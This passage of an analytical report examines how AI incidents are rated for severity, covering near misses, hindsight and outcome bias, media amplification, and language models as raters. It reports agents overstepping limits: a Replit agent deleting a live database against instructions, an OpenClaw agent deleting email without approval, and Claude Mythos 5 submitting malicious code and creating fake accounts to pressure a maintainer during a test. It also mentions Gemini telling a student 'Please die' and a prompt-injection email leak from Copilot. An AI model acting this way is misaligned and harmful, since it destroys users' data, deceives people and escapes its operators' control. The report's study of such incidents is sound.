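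However, the coders did not always require an injury to record physical harm. Their examples include a robotaxi that endangered children by failing to stop for a school bus. They may have treated the two cases differently because each incident could have only one code for harm to individuals. The student in handcuffs had suffered an actual harm that they could record, while the robotaxi had apparently caused only danger. Such a rule can lead coders to record a smaller harm that occurred and leave out a larger one that was narrowly avoided.

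The AI Incident Database has a single searchable field for harmed and nearly harmed parties, according to the guide by Atherton and McGregor, so a pedestrian hit by a car and one who jumped out of the way are both listed there. The difference appears only in the incident's title, description and attached reports.

An entry in the OECD monitor can record a possible harm without treating it as an actual one. One entry concerns apps that identify mushrooms from their appearance but cannot detect toxins. It lists the harm type as physical harm resulting in death, but classifies the event as a hazard because the article gave no sign that anyone had been poisoned. An automated system produced the classification, and its written explanation separates the type of harm from whether the harm occurred.

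*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* explains that annotators often cannot tell whether an intangible harm occurred or only had some chance of occurring. In one example, YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. According to the paper, this was a danger to society, but it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed.

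The paper also argues that some facts cannot be known, including whether a harm would have happened without the AI system. Rating potential severity presents the same problem, because the rater has to estimate what would have happened if nobody had stepped in.

In the database's Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, annotators mark each entry as known or potential to show how certain it is. They also record their reasoning and the passage that supports the entry. Later annotators can upgrade or downgrade the entry as evidence arrives. The taxonomy covers the technical causes of failures, not their severity, but a severity score could use the same labels. A rater could then record "no injury" as known and "death" as potential, instead of choosing between them.

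### The MIT tracker's three severity scores

The MIT tracker's data from 10 June 2026, which Giudici and colleagues analysed, give each incident three severity scores for each of ten types of harm. The direct score covers harm directly associated with the incident, the indirect score covers secondary harm, and the inferred score covers further harm that a language model inferred from the available information.

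If inferred severity meant potential severity, a large gap between an incident's direct and inferred scores would show that it ended better than it might have. Giudici and colleagues summarise each set of scores with an index that rises as more incidents are rated highly severe.

| Type of harm | Inferred | Direct | Inferred minus direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0.3678 | 0.3063 | 0.0615 |
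| Civil rights | 0.3583 | 0.3162 | 0.0421 |
| Privacy | 0.3505 | 0.3112 | 0.0393 |
| Democracy | 0.2998 | 0.2740 | 0.0258 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3253 | 0.3047 | 0.0206 |
| Physical | 0.2769 | 0.2730 | 0.0039 |
| Property | 0.2625 | 0.2595 | 0.0030 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2524 | 0.2514 | 0.0010 |
| Environmental | 0.2501 | 0.2499 | 0.0002 |
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 0.3588 | 0 |

The index is the area under a curve that plots the rank of each severity level against the share of incidents at or below it. If straight lines join the points, a category whose incidents are all at level 1 scores 0.25, almost exactly the environmental score. On the same assumption, the financial scores correspond to an average level of about 1.3 for direct harm and 1.7 for inferred harm. This conversion treats the levels as equally spaced, which they may not be, so it gives only a rough idea of the size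 of the gap.

Inferred severity is higher than direct severity in nine of the ten categories and equal in the other. The largest gaps are in financial harm, civil rights and privacy. The gap for physical harm is only about 0.02 of a level, although cars that narrowly miss pedestrians should produce a clear one. The gaps therefore do not seem to measure near misses.

More likely, the model often infers harm that probably happened but that the reports left out. An article about a voice-cloning scam, for example, may describe the method without saying how much money the victims lost. Incidents involving malicious actors are the largest group in the data, at 567 of 1,498. Giudici and colleagues do not define inferred severity as potential severity, and their results do not require that reading.

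The gaps therefore provide almost no evidence about outcome bias. A model produced all three scores after reading reports that included the outcome, so the outcome could have distorted any of them. Comparing the inferred scores of harmful and harmless incidents would not isolate outcome bias either, because those incidents differ in much more than how they ended.

### How outcomes affect which events are recorded

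Outcomes can distort the evidence before anyone assigns a severity score. *The Agent Incident Registry* contains 92 safety failures that no attacker triggered. Five ended without harm, and the other 87 (95%) caused real harm. In one of the 87, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to make changes.

According to the registry, its entries come from public disclosures rather than a sample of deployed agents, and people seldom report safeguards that work. The registry therefore doesn't show that 95% of such failures cause harm.

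*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) likewise observes that incident databases favour highly visible events. It recommends calculating bounds, a method due to the economist Charles Manski, to show how much the missing events could matter. If a fraction ρ of failures goes unrecorded and a share s of the recorded ones caused harm, then the true share that caused harm lies in this range:

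(1 − ρ)s ≤ true share ≤ (1 − ρ)s + ρ

The lower end of the range assumes that every unrecorded failure was harmless, and the upper end assumes that every one was harmful. If s is 95% and half of all failures go unrecorded, the true share could be anywhere from 47% to 97%. If nine in ten go unrecorded, it could be anywhere from 9% to nearly 100%. The same paper recommends logging failures that somebody caught before they did damage, which would show how often failures lead to harm.

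Most of the harmless events in the registry are security flaws that researchers disclosed responsibly or demonstrated themselves. The registry has 285 records of such flaws, of which only five caused real harm. In June 2025, for instance, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, and the registry lists no harmed customer. Most harmful records describe attacks or accidents, so if raters gave them higher severity scores, the difference could come from the type of event rather than from outcome bias.

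The people best placed to report a harmless failure seldom do so publicly. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) combined three public databases and found that the companies that provided or deployed the AI systems had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents studied. Journalists and other outsiders supply most of the rest, and they are more likely to hear about a deleted database than about a deletion that an engineer prevented. The paper also screened the OECD's entries for harm that had occurred, which was reasonable for its purposes but removed more near misses.

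Editorial rules exclude other events that ended without harm. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to presume that model errors confined to testing are outside the database's scope, as are security demonstrations that lead to neither harm nor credible near harm. These rules keep the archive manageable, but they mean that a dangerous capability discovered in a laboratory may never be recorded as an incident.

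Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI harms are so underreported that a database probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm, even if it overcounts some. Near misses are presumably underreported even more, since they give people less reason to complain, sue or call a reporter.

This selection could push raters' estimates in the opposite direction from outcome bias. A rater who learns about agents mainly from public records may believe that an unchecked failure nearly always ends in loss, and so overestimate the potential severity of a new one. The same rater may then rate a particular incident as less severe because it ended without harm. These two errors could partly cancel out, but not reliably.

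Records also tend to omit whether safeguards held, the detail that would help most in assessing a near miss. The sources lack this information for 390 of the registry's 487 records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* explains that public databases usually lack an agent's activity logs and written reasoning, which companies may consider sensitive. Without them, a rater often cannot tell whether an agent stopped because a control worked or by luck.

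### Gemini's message to a student

In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was asking Google's Gemini chatbot about problems facing older adults when it sent a reply that called the student a waste of time and resources and ended with "Please die. Please," CBS News reported. The student's sister was there and also saw the reply. The student told CBS News that the message had been frightening for more than a day. Google called the reply nonsensical and said that it broke the company's policies and that the company had taken action to prevent similar ones.

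Allmendinger and colleagues include the event among their incidents, so it appears in at least one of the three databases they used. They present it alongside another from the same month, in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Each counts as one incident. Their data classify incidents by type of risk and by who was harmed, but include no severity score for judging which was worse.

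Realised severity was low but probably not zero, because the student reported distress. How a scheme scores that distress depends on its categories. The MIT tracker's full scale includes psychological harm, but the ten categories in the June 2026 data do not. The message would fit best there under malicious content, which describes what Gemini wrote more than the message's effect on the student.

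Potential severity is harder to judge. The message probably had only a small chance of leading to serious injury for this student, who had a relative nearby. But the conversation was about ordinary coursework, so the same reply might have reached someone who was already suicidal. A rater assessing the risk of such replies across all of Gemini's users has to consider a possible death.

The two questions resemble the two empty crossings in the red-light example, where the rater had to decide whether the absence of a pedestrian was luck. The press coverage doesn't contain the answer to either question. To rate the Gemini case fairly, a rater also needs to know how often the chatbot produced such messages, which a single published conversation can't show. If the rate was one in a billion replies, the expected harm was small even though the worst credible outcome was a death.

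### The agent that deleted a researcher's email

In February 2026, an AI researcher at Meta stopped an OpenClaw agent while it was deleting her email. OpenClaw is open-source software that lets a language model act through a person's computer and accounts. By her own account, she had told the agent to suggest messages to delete or archive and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the agent's earlier instructions to make room, and it lost the order to wait. She could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

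This deletion had already begun, unlike one that somebody blocks at the last moment. Its realised severity depends on how many messages she lost, how much they mattered and whether she could restore them. The event may score low in a database that records only those losses.

Her account contains better evidence about potential severity. The instruction to wait was meant as a barrier, but it failed, and so did her attempts to stop the agent remotely. She was finally able to stop it because she noticed the deletions and was close enough to reach the machine. If she had been asleep or on a plane, the agent could have kept deleting. A rater should therefore attribute little of the outcome to the controls, unless the email service kept recoverable copies, which would be a separate barrier.

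Under the AI Incident Database's near-harm rule, her intervention could count as internal or external, because she was also the agent's operator. Editors could avoid the question by treating the messages already deleted as actual harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* would classify the event as a safety failure without an attacker, and as realised harm only if the deletions had a real consequence for her.

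### A test that affected a real project

Some incidents begin as tests but affect people who were not part of them. The AI Incident Database (2026) includes evaluations in its category for agents that act on accounts, infrastructure or other external systems, so an event that began as a test is not automatically excluded.

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted, but Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

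## How media attention affects severity ratings

Raters know about the Gemini message and the OpenClaw deletions because somebody publicised them. A rater who remembers the headlines, or who opens an entry with dozens of articles attached, may score an event higher than someone who reads the same facts in one short report. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from research on how people estimate the frequency of other dangers and how writers describe events whose outcomes they know.

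### Why famous dangers seem common

In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a mental shortcut they called availability, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, people heard a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. 80 of the 99 listeners wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous.

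A rater estimating how often hostile chatbot messages lead to injury may overestimate the frequency because of famous incidents. Potential severity depends on that probability, so the severity score would also be too high.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked participants, including college students and members of an American civic group, to judge the frequency of 41 causes of death. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also judged some causes to be more frequent than others that killed just as many people. Students thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many. When comparing two causes, participants usually picked the deadlier one if it killed at least twice as many people as the other.

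Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that people hear too much about some causes of death, and that some are easier to remember or imagine. Participants who were told to avoid these influences still could not correct their estimates. *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (Combs and Slovic, 1979) compared the number of deaths from different causes with the number of articles about them in two American newspapers. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide did, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on diseases.

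These two studies are the usual evidence that the press distorts people's sense of danger, but they are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) points out that the original researchers never tested statistically whether people overestimate dramatic causes of death. Its subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", sums up its conclusion. If Pachur is right, newspapers can overrepresent dramatic dangers without misleading readers about how common they are.

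The tendency to overestimate how often rare events happen could affect ratings of viral chatbot outputs even without press coverage. Suppose a certain kind of hostile message leads to a serious injury once in a million conversations, but a rater guesses once in ten thousand. The rater's estimate of potential severity is then 100 times too high. Few people have a good sense of the difference between such small probabilities.

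### How alarm can feed on itself

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson and colleagues, 1988) treats news of a danger as a signal that journalists, officials, campaigners and friends can strengthen or weaken as they pass it on. People's reactions also have consequences, such as new rules or lost sales. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a belief can spread because people keep hearing it. People who know little about a danger rely on what others seem to believe, and some who doubt the danger keep quiet to protect their reputations.

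A chatbot's offensive reply could go through this process in a few days. A user posts a screenshot, and a reporter writes about it. The company's apology becomes a second story, and a politician's demand for an inquiry becomes a third. Someone who first hears about the reply at this point sees the apology and the demand for an inquiry and reasonably assumes that something serious happened, although nobody has learned anything new about the reply since the first day.

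A potentially serious incident can also get no media attention. If engineers stop an agent from deleting a database and tell nobody outside the company, no reporter will ask what would have happened if they hadn't been there to stop it.

Both theories explain how alarm could grow or fade, but neither predicts by how much. They also don't imply that public alarm is usually mistaken, since a justified warning can spread in the same way.

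Records in the AI Incident Database suggest that controversy depends on more than the harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that Tesla crashes involving emergency vehicles caused a different level of controversy from other Tesla crashes. Journalists blamed the company after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, whereas people usually blame the driver in crashes involving automated cars. In a group of incidents in which governments harmed members of the public, sometimes through wrongful arrests, the researchers found only one official response, which they took as a sign of little debate. Official responses are a rough measure of attention, but a wrongful arrest is serious even if nobody responds to it.

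### Articles written with the ending in mind

Even a calm and accurate article can distort a rating if its author knew how the event ended. Researchers can study this on Wikipedia, which keeps old versions of its articles, by comparing the text from before and after an event. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) reports that early comparisons found hindsight bias in articles on disasters. For instance, eight weeks after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear power plant, the plant's article mentioned risks of the reactor type. The version from before the accident had left these risks out, although people already knew about them.

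Von der Beck tested whether hindsight bias passes from writers to their texts. In the experiment, 176 people read 11 short news items about an invented dam in Spain and wrote a Wikipedia-style article about it, alone or together. Some of them also learned that the dam had collapsed. Three raters, who did not know which writers had this information, scored how strongly each article suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable. Articles by writers who knew of the collapse averaged 2.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the others averaged 1.92, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. Writing together made no significant difference.

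The next experiment tested whether such texts affect readers. All 135 participants read general information about a Russian hydroelectric power station. One group learned nothing more, another learned that an accident had happened there, and a third also read the Wikipedia article written after the accident. Those who read the article rated the accident as more inevitable than did people who knew only that it had happened (d = 0.62). They also rated it as more likely and more foreseeable, but those differences were not statistically significant.

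In a larger study, 446 people from six countries read the Fukushima article as it stood either just before the accident or eight weeks after it. Readers of the later version rated the accident 1.2 points more likely on an 11-point scale and found it more foreseeable, but not more inevitable. Von der Beck repeated the study with 144 people, using a Vietnamese translation for the participants in Vietnam, and found the effect among Americans but not among the Vietnamese.

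Some of this shift may be reasonable. Someone who learns that a reactor type had known weaknesses has reason to think an accident more likely. But writers who know the outcome tend to favour facts that fit it, so an article can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

Ordinary editorial rules don't seem to prevent hindsight bias. *What determines hindsight bias in written work?* (Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, 2022) examined 40 Wikipedia articles and reported three experiments in which a total of 720 people wrote or edited articles. The bias depended on how strongly an event made people want an explanation, and on whether they had verifiable information about its causes. The study found no evidence that content policies affected the bias. Wikipedia's policies require a neutral point of view and reliable sources, but a one-sided selection of true facts can satisfy both. The AI Incident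 Database explicitly warns its editors about hindsight bias, but this may not help much either, since such warnings had no discernible effect in other research.

An article about a halted agent could slant the other way, because a writer who knows that no data was lost may give more space to the safeguards. But a safe ending leaves less to explain than a disaster does, so if Meuer and colleagues are right about the desire for an explanation, hindsight in articles probably raises severity scores for harmful incidents more than it lowers them for halted ones.

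Hindsight also appears in ordinary news. For *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), two trained annotators read 50 news articles and marked passages likely to trigger any of nine cognitive biases. After a third person settled the disagreements, 11 of the articles contained at least one passage that made an outcome seem more predictable than it was. The annotators agreed fairly well on which articles had such passages (kappa 0.63) but poorly on where they were, so an editor would find it hard to remove them reliably. The articles covered subjects such as COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, and the study did not measure effects on readers.

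### Repetition and speculation

A rater who reads 20 articles about an incident may learn little more than one who reads two. In a 1997 study, Bryant and Brockway asked people after the verdict in the O.J. Simpson murder trial how likely an acquittal had been beforehand. Von der Beck reports that participants showed no hindsight bias two days after the verdict, but did a week later. Bryant and Brockway suspected that the intense press coverage was the cause. They had not recorded what anyone read or watched, so the delay could have had another cause, such as people forgetting their predictions.

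In a later experiment, reported in *What drives increases in hindsight impressions after the reception of biased media*, Von Der Beck, Nestler and colleagues (2021) gave 190 people several short news items about an event and, a week later, one of several summaries. Repeating information that readers already knew increased their hindsight bias, as did adding new information. The researchers found no similar evidence that presenting the facts more coherently had an effect.

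The effect of repetition matters most for incident files. A tenth article based on the same press release doesn't justify a new severity estimate unless it adds new facts, which is a good reason to remove duplicates and commentary before rating.

People can show hindsight bias even when nobody knows the outcome. Days after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 vanished in March 2014, von der Beck asked people how likely various explanations were. A year later the plane was still missing, and 58 of them tried to recall their answers. On average, they had given a technical failure a 21% chance but remembered giving it 41%. Another 42 people, asked for their current view, put it at 50%. A plausible theory apparently had the same effect as a known outcome. Early articles about an AI incident often contain theories about its cause, and a rater may later remember one of those theories as having been obvious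 from the start.

### What a report count measures

The easiest way to measure the attention an incident received is to count the reports attached to it. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Each incident had between 1 and 58 reports, with an average of 4.9.

Those numbers also depend on who adds the reports. Most contributors submit only one, while a handful have submitted hundreds, and the most active are current or former editors of the database. An incident may therefore have many reports because an editor followed it closely.

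Counts from the OECD's monitor are not comparable. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, explains that Event Registry, a commercial service, collects news from around the world and uses software to group articles into incidents. Ledford searched for American incidents affecting workers between January 2023 and August 2024 and found 600, with 6,744 reports, or about 11 per incident. Ledford notes that some incidents, such as the Hollywood strikes, get heavy coverage regardless of how exposed workers in that industry are to harm from AI.

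At the time, the monitor took each incident's headline and summary from the article whose outlet had the most web traffic, so one popular outlet's description could determine how a reader first understood the event. The OECD now uses three articles for the severity entry, which reduces the dependence on a single outlet.

Coverage also affects which incidents people find. Ledford searched the 721 incidents then in the AI Incident Database for seven terms related to work, such as "hiring" and "workplace". Dividing the published totals gives these averages:

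| Incidents | Number | Reports per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a search term and concerned labour | 57 | 9.4 |
| Matched a search term but did not concern labour | 70 | 9.3 |
| Matched no search term | 594 | 4.0 |

The subject does not explain the difference, because irrelevant matches had as many reports as relevant ones. The difference probably arises because an incident with more articles has more text in which a search term can appear. A researcher who uses keywords to choose which incidents to rate will therefore tend to pick the more famous ones.

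Severity scores could rise in the same way without any psychological bias. Suppose that each report used by the MIT tracker has a 5% chance of mentioning a secondary harm, such as a user's distress or damage to somebody's reputation. The chance that at least one of n independent reports mentions it is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 5% for one report, 23% for five and 95% for 58. In practice, reporters copy one another, so the true increase would be smaller. Some of the increase would also make the scores more accurate, because a harm can be real even if only one reporter uncovered it. In that case, the inaccurate scores are the low ones given to incidents that nobody investigated.

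The tracker scores incidents from the AI Incident Database, so anyone can compare their severity scores with their report counts. A positive correlation would be hard to interpret because serious events should attract more journalists. Comparing coverage with an independent measure of harm can reduce this problem. The World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019) describes a project by Shen and colleagues that did this for causes of death in the United States, comparing each cause's share of deaths in official statistics with its share of Google searches and of coverage in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. AI incidents have no equivalent of a death register, and the databases rely on news reports, so a similar comparison would partly compare news coverage with data drawn from news coverage.

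An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could randomly assign raters to read either a single report of an incident or the same report plus 20 articles that add no facts. Any difference in the scores would then be an effect of attention.

### When coverage is good evidence

Journalists look for serious events, so a rater with few other facts can reasonably treat heavy coverage as some evidence that an incident was serious. Major online news outlets have tended to report more often on the diseases and injuries that kill more people worldwide. Coverage can be a useful guide to danger in general even if it overstates some dangers.

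A made-up example shows how useful. Suppose that 10% of AI incidents are serious, and that heavy coverage follows 60% of the serious ones but only 15% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a heavily covered incident is serious is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) ≈ 31%

For an incident without heavy coverage, the figure is about 5%. A rater who knew nothing else would be right to treat the two incidents very differently.

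But raters usually know more than that. If the file shows that a chatbot insulted a user, who was upset for a day, the rater already has the facts that coverage could only suggest, and the number of articles adds no information. Publicity, like an outcome, is legitimate evidence only about things the rater doesn't otherwise know.

A lack of press coverage is weaker evidence of low severity for halted agent mishaps than for most other events. If companies keep both trivial and serious mishaps to themselves, journalists will cover both kinds equally rarely. If 10% of mishaps are serious and 2% of each kind get heavy coverage, the probability that a mishap is serious is 10% with or without heavy coverage.

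Publicity can also be part of the harm. A chatbot's false accusation against a real person, or a humiliating deepfake, does more damage if a million people see it than if one person does. Realised severity should include that damage. The rater needs to separate the spread of the harmful material from coverage of the incident, which is difficult when a news article reproduces the accusation. An article that describes a deepfake without showing it may reduce the harm by warning people. If a chatbot gives one person a rude answer, a thousand articles about it don't make the answer worse for that person, unless the articles expose them to ridicule or abuse.

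### Famous outputs and unnoticed mishaps

Together, these effects suggest that raters will overrate some famous chatbot outputs that did little harm and underrate agent mishaps that were halted and that few people heard about. This inference comes from studies of other subjects, and one half of it is stronger than the other.

When an AI output is widely publicised but harms no one, the good outcome lowers its severity rating, while vivid coverage and repeated alarm raise it. The rating will be too high only if publicity has the stronger effect, and neither the studies of outcomes nor those of coverage compared the two effects. A scheme that scores only realised harm would limit the error, because the rater has to name a harm before giving a high score.

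A mishap that ends well and gets no media coverage has no publicity to offset the effect of its good outcome on the severity rating. The near-miss research also gives reason to expect raters to underrate it, unless the description draws attention to the danger. Its file will probably be short, with fewer facts about what stopped the agent, and a reporter is less likely to have asked how much the agent could have destroyed.

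When an incident is stopped partway, raters may underestimate its severity. Publicity could correct this by making the danger vivid, as the OpenClaw researcher's account of running to her computer may have done. But it could also push the rating too high. An agent that nearly deletes a well-known person's holiday photographs may get a higher severity rating than one that nearly deletes a small clinic's patient records, because more people heard about it.

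## Language models as severity raters

Language models produce the severity scores in the MIT tracker. How an incident ended and how much publicity it received can affect a model's scores through the reports in its prompt and through anything it learned about the incident in training. As with human raters, no published experiment appears to have tested this directly on AI incidents, so the evidence comes from the tracker's own checks and from tests of models on other kinds of judgement.

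### How the MIT tracker scores an incident

The tool that Mylius described in April 2025 calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice per incident. In the first call, the model reads the raw reports, summarises the incident, lists the reported harms by category and classifies the type and cause of the risk. In the second, it rates the severity of the harms in each category. It receives only structured information about the harms for this second call, because Mylius found that the reports' commentary contributed to misclassifications. The tool also stores a short justification for every decision and a rating of how reliable the analysis is, given the information in the reports.

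Hiding the commentary is a form of blinding. Fettach and De Bie list "they should have known" among the phrases that signal hindsight in news. Such phrases appear in the input to the first call but not the second. In the first call, an article written in an alarmed tone could still lead the model to list a harm that it would not list from a calmer one.

The second call's input still includes the outcome, because a list of reported harms describes how the incident ended. For the story of the cloned voice, the list might contain an attempted fraud, no money lost and a distressed victim. That is the right information for rating realised severity, which the tracker measures, but it would be a poor basis for rating potential severity, because the list may not mention how much the woman was about to send or that only one employee's suspicion stopped her.

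The tracker has grown since Mylius described it. The June 2026 data that Giudici and colleagues analysed contain 30 severity ratings per incident, so the current pipeline may differ in detail from that description.

### Agreement with human experts

In Mylius's spot-checks, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, and by much more for a few. Differences were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers. Some of the largest differences came from sparse or inconsistent reports.

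That figure is a poor guide to today's scores. The scale ran from 0 to 10 until June 2025, according to update notes from the AI Incident Tracker (2025), when the tool switched to a five-level scale and reclassified every incident. One point is now a quarter of the range, up from a tenth.

The best evidence since then is the MIT AI Risk Repository's pilot study of June 2026. Two reviewers separately rated the severity of ten incidents, agreed poorly (weighted kappa 0.31), then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus. Eight language models rated the same incidents. Several agreed with the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 agreeing most closely. Despite matching the consensus well on average, Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent. When run three times on the same incident, it repeated its answers only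 69% of the time across all the classification tasks, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.6.

This comparison favors the models. The human figure measures agreement between two reviewers who each made mistakes, while the models were compared with a consensus reached through discussion, which had probably corrected some of those mistakes. A third person might also have matched the consensus better than the two reviewers matched each other.

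A fairer test compares the model with each person separately. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* did this with 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. Two annotators worked from the same instructions as the model, and the model agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other. This is stronger evidence of reliability, but the task was to sort responses into types, not to rate severity.

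The pilot also showed how much the instructions matter. On the AI Act risk levels, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Opus 4.6 matched the human baseline. They developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has promised an article on how well the tracker agrees with human experts. Its overview page, *How is AI harming us?*, states that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study.

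### Tests for hindsight bias

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), an early large study, tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 1,000 tests per bias, all involving management decisions. Most tests compared a model's answers to two versions of a question that differed only in the part meant to trigger the bias. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and random answers scored about 0.

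The average score for hindsight bias was 0.33. In the most common form of the scoring formula, a model gets that score if its answer rises from 40% to 60%. All 20 models, which are now out of date, had positive scores, from 0.12 for the smallest Llama model to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. That Llama model failed to choose an answer in a third of all its tests, so its low score is not a sign of good judgement.

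Newer models behave differently, at least on simple problems. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. In one call, the model estimated how likely a consequence was. In a separate call, Jhang told the model that the consequence had happened and asked it to ignore this and predict from the situation alone. Fischhoff gave students much the same task in 1975, and they overestimated the likelihood of the ending they had read by 9.2 percentage points.

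GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made the opposite error, rating the outcome as slightly less likely when they knew it than when they did not. Going by the confidence bounds, the average drop was at least 0.3 to 2.4 points, depending on the model and its settings. The instruction to set the outcome aside seems partly responsible, because removing it raised estimates by 3.9 points for Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher reasoning setting. Jhang does not identify the cause of the overall drop. One possibility is that the models had already seen the situations, which come from a public test set.

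An error of this size would have little effect on the severity rating. Suppose a model would put the chance of losing 10,000 files at 40% if it didn't know the outcome. When told that the files survived, it overcorrects by two points and estimates 42%, which raises potential severity from 4,000 files to 4,200. If it instead shifted 9.2 points towards the known outcome, as Fischhoff's students did, potential severity would fall to about 3,100 files.

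Current models may still show hindsight bias. Incident files are longer and messier than Jhang's everyday situations, and they often explain why the ending came about. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models comparing clinical timelines, which are more like incident files, shifted their judgements in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

### Earlier scores and other people's blame

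A model's prompt can also contain other people's verdicts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they added to the prompt that the text was a revision and had earlier received a certain score. They drew that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

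Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they were given the added information. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the average grade fell by 0.71 points and the share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points. The largest standardised effect was d = 0.71, for a small Llama model. The researchers tried remedies for these numerical grades on only one combination of model and task, and neither a warning to disregard the added information nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the total effect.

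The earlier score may not be the whole cause, since the prompt also described the text as a revision. In a closer look at selected models, the presence of an earlier score mattered more than its exact value. Either way, an incident tracker should leave the old score out of the prompt when a model rescores an incident after new reports arrive.

Public outrage may also sway a model's severity rating. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. When they added a sentence of social blame to a post, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, became more likely to blame the narrator.

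Trivial edits to the posts changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, about as many as would change if the models simply answered again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. The changes were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, much as outcomes affect people's judgments most when it is unclear how well someone acted. The format of the task mattered even more. When the researchers asked the question in three ways, a model gave the same verdict all three times in only 36% of cases.

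The added blame had some relevance, because friends who know the narrator may have good reasons for their opinion. Strangers angry about a screenshot of a chatbot have less information. Nobody has tested whether models give their anger less weight for that reason, but quoting it in an incident report could raise the severity score in the same way.

### Past cases as a guide

A designer might try to make severity scores consistent by showing the model similar past incidents and their scores. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, studied this approach for refund, warranty and claim requests. They chose 65 borderline requests under the public policies of nine companies or agencies and showed each with three closely similar past cases. They then changed either the decisions recorded for those cases or the facts.

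The table's first column of figures gives the change in the approval rate, in percentage points, when the same past cases were shown with approvals instead of denials. The second gives the change when no decisions were shown and past cases whose facts deserved approval replaced ones whose facts deserved denial.

| Model | Recorded approvals instead of denials | Facts that deserved approval instead of denial |
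|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 (not significant) | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 (not significant) | −19.0 |

Four models followed the recorded decisions, and the largest Claude and GPT models did not. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria take precedence reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions at all reduced the effect only to 29.1 points.

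This study shows how outcome bias could spread from human raters to a model. If human raters gave low scores to mishaps that were stopped in time because nothing was lost, a model that follows the recorded scores would repeat the error on the next such mishap. The study does not test for outcome bias, because the outcomes it records are earlier decisions rather than how events ended.

The second column shows a separate problem, which affected all seven models. Their judgment of a case depended on the cases shown beside it. One guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. Beside cases with no water at all, this looked like a minor inconvenience, and DeepSeek refused the refund every time. An agent that somebody stopped halfway through a deletion could look just as minor beside three agents that destroyed whole databases.

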